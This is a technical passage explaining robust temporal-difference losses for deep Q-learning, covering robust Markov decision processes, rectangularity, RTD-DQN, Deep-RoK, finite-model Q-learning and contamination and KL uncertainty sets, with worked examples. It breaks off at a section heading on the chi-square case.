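# Robust temporal-difference losses for deep Q-learning: training against the worst case under model mismatch

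## What does deep Q-learning minimise, and what goes wrong when the model is wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible over time. Deep Q-learning, a standard method, trains a neural network to estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The network learns these estimates from experience in one environment, often a simulator, and they can be badly off in another environment that behaves slightly differently. A robust temporal-difference loss is a training objective meant to guard against this. It trains the network to predict the lowest expected reward across a set of plausible environments, rather than the expected reward in the training environment.

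### Markov decision processes and the Q-function

The usual mathematical model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition model. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Examples of a state include the position of a self-driving vehicle and the health of a patient under treatment (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

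A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. Its quality is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the infinite sum finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the sum cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. A discount factor close to 1 gives distant rewards more weight, but it also means that a mistake about the environment can add up over more steps.

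The Q-function of a policy gives, for every state and action, the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Write $Q^*$ for the Q-function of the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The greedy policy, which takes the action with the largest $Q^*$ in each state, is optimal. When $P$ is known and there are few states, we can compute $Q^*$ by starting from any guess for $Q$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, called the Bellman update. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

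### The DQN loss

In most problems of interest the agent does not know $P$, and there are far too many states for a table. Q-learning, an algorithm from around 1990, deals with the first difficulty by using observed transitions in place of the probabilities. Mnih and colleagues added a neural network to deal with the second, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their 2015 version, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, learned 49 Atari video games with one network architecture. The network in this method is the deep Q-network, or DQN, and its loss is

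$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big(y-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2,\qquad y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-).$$

The average runs over recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. The label $y$ is called the target, and the difference $y-Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. It compares an estimate made at one moment with a better-informed estimate made one step later. Training uses ordinary gradient steps that treat $y$ as a constant and move $Q(s,a;\theta)$ towards it.

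Two devices keep this stable. The first is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which the algorithm draws small random batches. It typically holds the latest million transitions, according to *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Random draws break up the close correlation between successive moments in a game, and the buffer lets the algorithm use each transition many times. The second device is the target network, a frozen copy of the weights, written $\theta^-$ above, which the algorithm replaces with the current weights only at intervals. Without it, every gradient step would also shift the labels that the network is trained to fit.

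The label uses a single observed next state, although the Bellman equation calls for an average over all of them. This works because of a simple fact about the frozen network. Once $\theta^-$ is fixed, $\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$ is just a number attached to each possible next state. The environment draws $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, so the expected label is

$$\mathbb{E}(y\mid s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-),$$

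which is exactly the Bellman update of the frozen network. Any one label may be far too high or too low, but the errors cancel on average; in statistical language the label is an unbiased sample of the update. The squared loss then does the averaging. For a given state and action, the expected squared TD error equals the squared distance between $Q(s,a;\theta)$ and the mean label, plus the variance of the label. The weights $\theta$ have no influence on that variance, so the network minimises the loss by predicting the mean. (The frozen network may of course be wrong about the worth of the next state. That is a separate error, and repeated updates are supposed to remove it.)

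The Bellman update is linear in the transition probabilities, so a single sampled next state can stand in for the average over next states. The probabilities come from whatever environment generated the data.

### A small error that reverses the best action

The nominal model is the transition model that generates the training data, whether a simulator or a model fitted to records. Model mismatch is any difference between the nominal model and the environment where the policy is used. Deep Q-learning has no term for this difference. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it finds the best policy for the nominal model.

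*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a three-state example with a start state, a good state G and a bad state B. From the start, action 1 leads to G with probability $p$ and to B otherwise, and action 2 reverses these probabilities. Leaving G gives a reward of 1, all other transitions give 0, and both G and B lead straight back to the start. By the Bellman equation, the value of action 1 at the start is $\gamma(2p-1)$ higher than that of action 2, so action 1 is better when $p > 1/2$ and action 2 is better when $p < 1/2$.

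Suppose the simulator has $p=0.52$ and the real environment has $p=0.48$. The policy that is optimal in the simulator always takes action 1, which is always the wrong choice in the real environment. With $\gamma=0.9$ it earns a discounted total of about 2.27, whereas always taking action 2 would earn 2.46. The loss is necessarily small this close to a tie, so the example does not show that small errors are ruinous. But nothing in the simulator would reveal a larger loss. If the real $p$ is 0.2, the same policy earns 0.95 when 3.79 is attainable. A higher discount factor also increases the loss, because the agent repeats the wrong choice over a longer effective future. At $\gamma=0.99$, the same mismatch between 0.52 and 0.48 reduces the total by about 2 units of reward instead of 0.19.

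In larger problems the dependence is harder to see, because a policy's value involves products of transition probabilities over many steps. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observe that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to these probabilities, while estimates of them are often far from accurate. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, state that when an agent learns from a misspecified simulator, ordinary Q-learning and its relatives can converge to policies arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, though this does not mean they usually do. More data would help if the mismatch came only from a shortage of real records. In their setting, more data from the simulator does not fix the mismatch, because a simulator with, for example, the wrong friction coefficient keeps that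 error however long the agent trains.

### The robust Markov decision process

One response is to stop treating the transition model as known. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui replaced the single model $P$ by a set $\mathcal{P}$ of models. This is the uncertainty set, and the resulting problem is the robust Markov decision process. If $R(\pi,P)$ denotes the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under model $P$, the aim is now

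$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

The literature often describes the minimum as the move of an adversary, or of "nature", that picks the worst model after seeing the policy. This is only a way of talking about the minimum, and it doesn't assume that the environment is actually hostile. If the true environment lies in $\mathcal{P}$, the policy's value there is at least its worst-case value over $\mathcal{P}$.

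A typical uncertainty set contains every model whose distance from the nominal one is at most a chosen radius. When the radius is zero, the set contains only the nominal model, and the robust problem reduces to the ordinary one.

Grand-Clément shows that, for an arbitrary set of possible models, even evaluating the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The difficulty comes from links between parts of the model. If one unknown parameter governs the transitions out of several states, the value that hurts most in one state may help in another, so the worst case has to be computed for all those states together.

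Rectangularity removes these links. It is the assumption that the worst-case model may be chosen separately for each state-action pair. Formally, each pair has its own set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of probability distributions over next states, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains every combination of choices from these sets. The overall minimum then splits into many small ones, and the Bellman equation survives with a single change:

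$$Q^*_{\mathrm{rob}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\max_{a'}Q^*_{\mathrm{rob}}(s',a').$$

This is the robust Bellman equation. Its right-hand side, applied to an arbitrary Q-function, is the robust Bellman operator. Chen and colleagues state that the equation has exactly one solution, that repeatedly applying the operator converges to it, and that the greedy policy with respect to this solution is the best robust policy from every starting state.

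In the three-state example, robustness changes the choice of action only when uncertainty can lower one action's value more than the other's. Suppose the nominal probability of reaching G is $p = 0.52$ for action 1 and 0.48 for action 2. If each probability can vary by up to 0.05, the worst cases are 0.47 and 0.43, so the robust policy still chooses action 1. If only action 1's probability is uncertain, its worst case of 0.47 is below action 2's known 0.48, so the robust policy switches to action 2 even though action 1 is better in the nominal model.

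### What rectangularity costs

Rectangularity is a strong assumption and often false. As Grand-Clément states the example, the same $p$ governs both actions, so when action 1 does badly, action 2 must do well. If $p$ can be anywhere between 0.47 and 0.57, an agent that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin still reaches G half the time. The rectangular version allows a model in which both actions do badly at once, so no policy can guarantee reaching G with probability greater than 0.47.

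*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning (2023)* raises a similar objection using a shopkeeper's inventory. Demand may be uncertain, but it should not depend on how much the shopkeeper has just ordered. A rectangular set allows demand to be low exactly when the order was large and high when it was small. The paper proposes a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, under which the worst case may vary from state to state but cannot depend on the action taken. This is more realistic for the shop but less convenient for Q-learning, because the best policy may have to randomise, as with the coin, in which case picking the action with the largest Q-value no longer finds it.

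*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that these two kinds of rectangularity are the only ones that work with Bellman-type equations in full generality. A problem with particular rewards may still be solvable without them, but a method meant for any reward function, such as deep Q-learning, has to assume one or the other.

Iyengar distinguishes a static adversary, which must keep to one model, from a dynamic adversary, which may switch models over time. As quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), Iyengar shows that both give the same worst case for a stationary policy, one that uses the same action probabilities whenever it visits a state. The distinction does matter for an agent that can learn while acting. Suppose that in Grand-Clément's example the shared $p$ is either 0 or 1 and never changes.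 The best stationary policy is again the coin toss, worth 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that tosses the coin once, observes the resulting state and then keeps to the action that leads to G is guaranteed 4.29. A greedy policy read off a fixed Q-network cannot do this unless the state includes some record of the past, so the robust approach gives up whatever the agent might have gained by working out which environment it is in.

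### The robust loss

With the robust Bellman equation in hand, the change to deep Q-learning is short to write down. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor (2017), in *Deep Robust Kalman Filter*, kept the squared loss and the frozen target network and replaced the label:

$$L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big(y_{\mathrm{rob}}-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2,$$

$$y_{\mathrm{rob}}=r+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-).$$

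The label $y_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the robust target, and $y_{\mathrm{rob}}-Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the robust TD error. The recorded transitions still come from the nominal model, and only the label is pessimistic. The minimum is over the expected value of the next state, so the target uses the worst transition probabilities the uncertainty set permits rather than the worst possible next state.

In statistics, a "robust loss" is one that limits the influence of outlying errors. It is easily confused with a loss that is robust to model mismatch, because both appear in deep Q-learning code. The absolute loss grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, and the Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold. Either can stabilise training when a few labels are extreme, but neither accounts for any transition model other than the one that produced the data. They can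 even move the estimate away from the worst case. In the three-state example with $p=0.52$, the label for action 1 settles at about 2.90 after a move to G and 2.00 after a move to B, with a mean of 2.46. The absolute loss is smallest at the median, 2.90, which is the value the action would have if this one move were certain to reach G and later moves kept their usual odds. A Huber loss with its threshold at 1 gives 2.46, since no error here is large enough to reach the linear part. But when disasters are rare and severe, they are the outliers, so either loss reduces their influence. A programmer can put a robust target inside a Huber loss, but only the target offers any protection against model mismatch.

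The minimum also makes the robust loss hard to use. Each entry in the replay buffer records one next state, which is enough to compute the ordinary label. Computing the robust label as written requires every next state that might have occurred, the frozen network's value for each, and the least favourable probabilities that the uncertainty set allows.

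## How does the loss change when the alternative models are known?

The worst case is easiest to compute when the alternative models can be listed. An engineer may not know how long a robot's arm will be, but can simulate the arm at five different lengths. The uncertainty set is then those five simulators, and the minimum in the robust target is the smallest of five numbers. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor built RTD-DQN (robust temporal-difference DQN) for this situation. They tried it on Cart-Pole, a standard test problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and treated the pole's length and the cart's mass as uncertain.

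### RTD-DQN step by step

RTD-DQN differs from ordinary deep Q-learning only in what it stores and how it computes the label.

1. In state $s$ the agent takes the action $a$ with the highest Q-value or, with a small probability, a random action.
2. The environment returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The algorithm also obtains a list $\tilde S(s,a)$ of the states that could have followed under the models in the uncertainty set.
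3. The algorithm stores $(s,a,r,s',\tilde S)$ in the replay buffer.
4. It draws a random batch from the buffer and computes the robust target $y_{\mathrm{rob}}$ for each entry, using the frozen target network to value the states in $\tilde S$.
5. It changes the weights in proportion to the robust TD error:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\big(y_{\mathrm{rob}}-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta),$$

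averaged over the batch, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

The agent then continues from $s'$, never from one of the alternative states.

Cart-Pole's laws of motion contain no randomness, so each combination of pole length and cart mass leads to exactly one next state. The minimum over transition probabilities then becomes a minimum over the stored list:

$$y_{\mathrm{rob}}=r+\gamma\min_{\tilde s\in\tilde S(s,a)}\ \max_{a'}Q(\tilde s,a';\theta^-).$$

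To produce the list in step 2, the simulator has to start from exactly the state $s$, apply the action $a$, and return the next state for each candidate model. This is easy in Cart-Pole, where the state is four numbers (the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole) and the program can evaluate the equations of motion again with another pole length. A physical robot can't do this, because it would have to return to exactly the same position and speed with a different arm attached. The list also requires more computation. With five candidates, the target network has to evaluate five next states per label instead of one.

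The RTD-DQN formula uses the recorded reward for every candidate, which can produce wrong labels. In Cart-Pole, the reward is 1 while the pole stands and 0 when it falls, which ends the episode. If the nominal pole stays up and a longer one falls, the correct label for the longer pole is 0, but the formula gives 1 plus the network's discounted output for a fallen pole. The network has no training data from that state. A careful implementation therefore needs each simulator to return a reward and report whether the episode has ended.

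### The worst case and the average

Suppose the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The frozen network's value for the next state is 12 under the nominal pole length, 9 under a second length and 4 under a third. The ordinary target is $1+0.9\times12=11.8$, and the robust target is $1+0.9\times4=4.6$. Averaging over the three models gives a target of $1+0.9\times25/3=8.5$. If the network currently predicts 10, training on the ordinary target raises the prediction, while training on the average or robust target lowers it, with TD errors of $-1.5$ and $-5.4$ respectively.

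Suppose a second action also gives a reward of 1 but leads to a state worth 7 whatever the length of the pole. Its target is 7.3 under all three methods. An agent trained on the ordinary or averaged target still prefers the first action, but one trained on the robust target switches to the second.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) tried both the minimum and the average in an algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as forces. They call the averaged version "soft-robust". Each task has three simulators, and the agent acts only in the nominal one.

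Which target is better depends on what the designer wants. The average makes sense for a fleet of robots with the three pole lengths in equal numbers, if only the total reward matters. But the designer has to judge the proportions. If 60 per cent of the robots had the third length and the rest were evenly split, the averaged target would fall to about 6.9 and the second action would become the best choice. The robust target stays at 4.6 whether the third length is common or very rare. This helps when nobody knows the proportions, but one unrealistic simulator on the list can lower the labels everywhere. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes methods that optimise an expectation over part of the uncertainty set as less conservative, and takes an expectation over the set itself.

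Domain randomisation, a common technique in robotics, also uses several simulators, but to generate the data. In the version that Mankowitz and colleagues tested, three copies of the agent each act in a different simulator, and training averages their TD errors. Each label is an ordinary one from a single simulator. In the example, the three labels are 11.8, 9.1 and 4.6. If they occur equally often for the same state and action, the prediction that minimises the squared loss is their mean, again 8.5. Using more varied simulators does not by itself make this a worst-case estimate.

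Mankowitz and colleagues report that the soft-robust agent nevertheless did better than domain randomisation on two tasks, and they attribute this to a different type of generalisation. That explanation is uncertain. The two methods have the same average label wherever the simulators contribute equally, so the difference in performance may come from which states each agent visits or how noisy its labels are.

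### A short list can miss the worst case

In Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor's Cart-Pole experiment, the pole could be 0.2 to 1.4 metres long and the cart could weigh 0.1 to 7 kilograms. At the start of each episode, they drew five values at random from each range to form that episode's uncertainty set.

Five draws can easily miss the harmful values. If the harmful pole lengths are the longest tenth of the range, the probability that all five draws miss them is $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent. If harm requires both a pole in the longest tenth and a cart in the heaviest tenth, the draws miss that combination 83 per cent of the time when the algorithm tries all 25 combinations of five lengths and five masses, and 95 per cent when it forms only five pairs.

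Each episode draws new lengths, so the harmful ones are eventually sampled, but the target is still too high. The squared loss averages over labels, so the network learns the average of many five-draw minima. Suppose the value of the next state falls steadily from 12 at one end of the range to 4 at the other. The lowest of five uniform draws is then 5.33 on average, and the average label is 5.8 instead of the worst-case 4.6. With twenty draws, it would be about 4.9.

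Using only the two ends of the range works if the value only rises or only falls with length, but fails if the worst length is in between, for example because the pole's natural swing matches the timing of the pushes. If an intermediate length led to a state worth 2, the correct robust target would be 2.8, but a list with the values 12, 9 and 4 would still give 4.6. The choice of list also mattered in a pendulum task with training lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres. Mankowitz and colleagues replaced the 1.2-metre length with longer ones, and performance at 1.5 to 1.7 metres improved as the replacement came closer to those lengths.

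The Robust Options DQN uses the same kind of target with a fixed list of alternative models. Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Learning Robust Options* to learn two tasks with one network. An option is a reusable sub-policy with its own conditions for starting and stopping. The network has three hidden layers, with separate copies of the last layer for Cart-Pole and for Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself upwards. Each episode activates and trains the copy for its task. The loss contains the robust TD error from RTD-DQN, but a sign error in the printed formula adds the discounted worst-case value to $Q(s,a)$ instead of subtracting it.

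The Cart-Pole experiment used five pole lengths between 0.5 and 5 metres, drawn once from a normal distribution before training. The agent trained only with the 0.5-metre pole. Fixing the lengths keeps the labels consistent across episodes, but any length not drawn is absent for the entire run.

The normal distribution also has no effect after the lengths are drawn, because the minimum does not depend on how likely each length is. *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019) describes this lack of a distribution as a weakness and proposes conditional value at risk, the mean over a chosen worst fraction of cases. For the single step above, with three equally likely lengths and the worst two thirds of cases, the next-state value is 6.5 and the target is 6.85, between the robust target and the average.

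### Deep-RoK and uncertainty about the weights

RTD-DQN keeps a single estimate of the network's weights. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor's second algorithm, Deep-RoK (deep robust Kalman filter), also tracks how uncertain those weights are. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It keeps a current estimate and a covariance matrix that describes the likely errors in that estimate. The extended Kalman filter handles nonlinear measurements by approximating them as linear around the current estimate.

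In Deep-RoK the unknown quantity is the vector of weights, and the robust target plays the role of the measurement:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+v_t,\qquad y_{\mathrm{rob}}=Q(s,a;\theta_t)+n_t.$$

Here $v_t$ is a small random drift and $n_t$ is measurement noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

Two Gaussian assumptions turn this model into a loss. Before the new label arrives, the weights follow a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta$ (the previous estimate) and covariance $\Sigma$. Given the weights, the label follows a normal distribution around the network's prediction, with variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable weights after seeing the label are those that maximise the product of the two densities. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping constants gives

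$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big(y_{\mathrm{rob}}-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2+\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

The first term is the robust loss, rescaled. The second penalises movement away from the previous estimate, heavily for weights that earlier data have already pinned down and lightly for the others. For a single transition, the update is

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\hat\theta+K\big(y_{\mathrm{rob}}-Q(s,a;\hat\theta)\big),\qquad K=\frac{\Sigma q}{q^\top\Sigma q+\sigma^2},$$

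where $q$ is the gradient of $Q(s,a;\theta)$ at $\hat\theta$. The vector $K$, the Kalman gain, works like a separate learning rate for each weight.

These steps can be very large. For a network with one weight and a gradient of 1, the paper's initial variance of 1 and $\sigma^2$ of 0.001 give a gain of 0.999. If the network predicts 11.8 and the robust target is 4.6, a single update moves the prediction to 4.61. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.001 would move it by less than 0.01. The first update reduces the variance to about 0.001, but the paper's drift setting adds 0.01 to it at every step, which keeps the gain near 0.92.

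According to the paper's theorem on Deep-RoK, the update minimises $L$ at each step. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor prove this by replacing the network with its linear approximation at $\hat\theta$, setting the derivative of $L$ to zero and solving for the weights. For an actual neural network, the update therefore minimises an approximation to $L$. They also treat the robust target as a constant, and the proof would work for any other constant. They first prove the same result for the ordinary target and then reuse the argument.

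So the theorem is about optimisation, and I would not read the word "robust" in it as a guarantee about the policy.

It does not show that repeated updates approach the robust Q-function, that the resulting policy has a higher worst-case return, or that the list of models includes the real environment.

Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor also describe the Kalman gain as passing information from the uncertainty about transitions to the uncertainty about weights. The formulas support only a weak version of this. The gain and the updated covariance, $\Sigma-K(q^\top\Sigma q+\sigma^2)K^\top$, depend on the gradient, the covariance $\Sigma$ and the noise settings, but not on the label. A wider range of pole lengths lowers the label, which shifts the estimate $\hat\theta$, but it can increase the uncertainty about the weights only indirectly, through gradients at the new estimate. Deep-RoK did outperform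 RTD-DQN on Cart-Pole, but without a Kalman filter trained on ordinary labels for comparison, the advantage could reflect faster fitting.

The covariance matrix also limits the size of the network. The Cart-Pole network has 562 weights, so the matrix has about 316,000 entries. A network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries.

### Q-learning over a finite list of models

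When next states are random, drawing one from each simulator and keeping the lower value underestimates the worst-case expected value on average. This doesn't happen in Cart-Pole, because its physics are deterministic. Suppose two identical simulators each lead to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0 with equal probability. Both have an expected value of 0.5, so the worst case is also 0.5. But the lower of the two draws is 1 only when both are 1, so it averages 0.25. Averaging 100 draws from each simulator before taking the minimum raises this to about 0.47.

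Sester and Decker (2026), in *Q-Learning Under Finite Model Uncertainty*, avoid the problem by choosing the model before drawing the label. Their algorithm uses a table of Q-values and a finite list of simulators, and records how often each simulator has produced each next state. At every step, it uses these records to estimate which simulator currently has the lowest expected reward plus discounted next-state value. It then draws a fresh transition from every simulator, updates the Q-value using the chosen simulator's transition, and adds all the transitions to the records. Because the choice comes before the draw, an unlucky draw cannot influence which simulator supplies the label. They prove that the table converges to the robust optimum with probability 1, under the usual conditions on step sizes and on continued visits to every state and action.

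They also outline a deep version for continuous states. It averages several draws from each simulator, takes the lowest average as the target, and fits a network to that target with the squared loss. The computation grows in proportion to the number of simulators, the small downward bias returns, and the convergence proof no longer applies.

The main example is a betting game. Each round consists of ten coin tosses, and the state is the number of heads. The player can bet one dollar that the next total will be higher, bet one dollar that it will be lower, or sit out. A tie loses the bet. With fair coins, the best policy bets on "higher" at totals of 0 to 4, sits out at 5, and bets on "lower" at 6 or more.

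Suppose the coins might instead come up heads with probability 0.6. At a total of 6, betting on "lower" gains 25 cents on average with fair coins and loses 27 cents with the biased ones, so the robust policy sits out at 6 as well. It keeps all the other bets, since each has a positive expected payoff with both kinds of coin. The expected profit per round, in dollars, follows from the binomial distribution:

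| Probability of heads | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy (fair coins) | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Robust policy (list of 0.5 and 0.6) | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The robust policy earns 5 cents less per round than the ordinary policy if the coins are fair and 7 cents more if they are biased towards heads. It also does worse than the ordinary policy if the coins are biased towards tails, which is not on the list. Sester and Decker stress that no policy in their comparison is best for every coin.

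A ball around one model cannot express this one-sided suspicion. A Wasserstein ball, one common type, contains every distribution that can be made by moving the reference distribution's probability by at most a given average distance. Coins with a 0.6 chance of heads raise the average total from 5 to 6, so a ball around the fair coins needs a radius of at least 1 to include them. That ball also includes coins with a 0.4 chance of heads, which are at distance 1 in the other direction. With those coins, betting on "higher" at a total of 4 loses 27 cents on average. A policy that is robust over the ball has to give up this bet, although it gains 25 cents with fair coins and 67 cents with the coins the player was worried about. A smaller ball centred on a 0.55 chance of heads would leave out the 0.4 coins, but it would still contain distributions that no set of ten identical coins could produce.

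A list is useful because its members can be chosen freely, not because it is finite. Sester and Decker point out that adding every probabilistic mixture of the listed models leaves the robust target unchanged, because no weighted average of 12, 9 and 4 is below 4. However, a list containing only a 0.5-metre pole and a 1.5-metre pole does not necessarily cover the lengths in between, because choosing at random between the two poles is different from using a 1-metre pole.

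A fine enough list of models can approximate a continuous range of parameters, and Sester and Decker give error bounds for problems with finitely many states. They warn that the computation may become substantial. For example, ten values for each of three parameters give 1,000 simulators to query at every state and action. All of these algorithms also need a working simulator for each alternative, and Sester and Decker note that observations from a single unknown environment cannot replace these simulators.

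## How can the worst case be computed from one model's data?

Often there is only one simulator or a file of past records, so nobody can run the alternative models and take the smallest result. The uncertainty set is then usually a ball containing infinitely many models, and all the data come from the nominal model at its centre. One could reweight the data, counting each recorded transition more or less heavily according to its probability under another model. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this because such weights often have high variance. It instead uses duality to replace the search over models with a search over a single number, the dual variable. This requires estimating expectations only under the nominal model.

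All the formulas use the same example. An action gives a reward of 1 and leads to one of three states, which the frozen network values at 10, 6 and 0. Their nominal probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The nominal mean is 8.2, so the ordinary target is $1+0.9\times8.2=8.38$. $V(s')$ is the frozen network's value of a next state, $\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$, and $p$ is the nominal distribution. Unless stated otherwise, no state in the problem has a value below 0.

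### Contamination

The simplest uncertainty set needs no dual variable at all. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, took it from robust statistics, where it goes back to Peter Huber's work in the 1960s. In this R-contamination model, the next state follows the nominal distribution with probability $1-R$ and an arbitrary distribution $q$ with probability $R$:

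$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\{(1-R)\,p+R\,q:\ q\text{ any distribution over states}\}.$$

*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for systems that suffer random perturbations, attacks or outliers in sampling. The worst $q$ puts all its probability on the state with the lowest value, so the target for an observed next state $s'$ is

$$y_{\mathrm{rob}}=r+\gamma(1-R)\,V(s')+\gamma R\min_{\tilde s}V(\tilde s).$$

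Wang and Zou minimise costs, so their version uses a maximum instead of the minimum used here. With $R=0.1$, the worst-case mean in the example is $0.9\times8.2+0.1\times0=7.38$ and the target is 7.64.

This target, like the ordinary one, is linear in the nominal probabilities, so a single observed next state is enough. The three possible labels are 9.1, 5.86 and 1, and their average, weighted by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, is again 7.64. Wang and Zou's algorithm therefore stores only a table of Q-values, as ordinary Q-learning does, and never estimates the transition probabilities.

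If $R$ is the same for every state and action, the last term adds the same constant to every label, because the lowest value does not depend on the current state or action. In a problem that never ends, adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. The robust policy is therefore the best policy in the nominal model for an agent that gives less weight to future rewards, and ordinary Q-learning can learn it with the discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$, which is 0.81 here instead of 0.9. A fair test of contamination should include ordinary Q-learning with this smaller discount factor as a baseline.

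Liang, Ma and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They call the contamination set "probability-agnostic" and say it can be too conservative because the contaminating distribution $q$ ignores the nominal probabilities. The contamination model is still used, for example in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

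### Kullback-Leibler divergence, derived in full

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ is from $p$ by the average logarithm of their ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{s'}q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is zero when $q$ and $p$ are equal, positive otherwise, and infinite if $q$ gives positive probability to a state that has zero probability under $p$. The uncertainty set of radius $\rho$ contains every $q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le\rho$.

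To find the lowest mean over this set, pick any number $\beta>0$ and tilt the nominal distribution towards low values:

$$q_\beta(s')=\frac{p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\beta}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big].$$

Now take any other distribution $q$ in the ball and measure its divergence from the tilted one. Substituting the definition of $q_\beta$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[V]}{\beta}+\log Z_\beta.$$

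The left-hand side cannot be negative. Rearranging, and using the fact that $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is at most $\rho$, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V]\ \ge\ -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big]-\beta\rho.$$

The distribution $q$ has disappeared from the right-hand side. Every choice of $\beta$ therefore gives a floor under the mean value of every model in the ball, and computing it takes only an expectation under the nominal model. The floor is exact when $q$ equals $q_\beta$ and $q_\beta$ lies on the surface of the ball, so we choose the $\beta$ that puts it there. This is the same as choosing the highest floor:

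$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[V]=\max_{\beta\ge0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big]-\beta\rho\Big\}.$$

For a radius of 0.069, the floor in the example is 6.49 at $\beta=5$, 6.92 at $\beta=10$ and 6.55 at $\beta=20$. The maximum is very close to $\beta=10$, where the tilted probabilities are 0.551, 0.235 and 0.214. Their mean is 6.92, and the robust target is $1+0.9\times6.92=7.23$. (If the radius exceeds $\log 10\approx2.3$, the ball includes the distribution that always leads to the state worth 0. The best floor is then 0, which the formula approaches as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.)

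Any dual variable $\beta$ gives a lower bound on the worst-case value, so a bad choice can only make the target too low, provided the expectation is exact. Estimates from a few samples are biased because the formula takes the logarithm of the expectation, which makes it nonlinear in the nominal probabilities.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, use this dual inside the Bellman update. They also treat the reward distribution as uncertain, so their update has a second term of the same form for the reward. When the reward is known, that term is $r$.

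### The general recipe and the chi-square case

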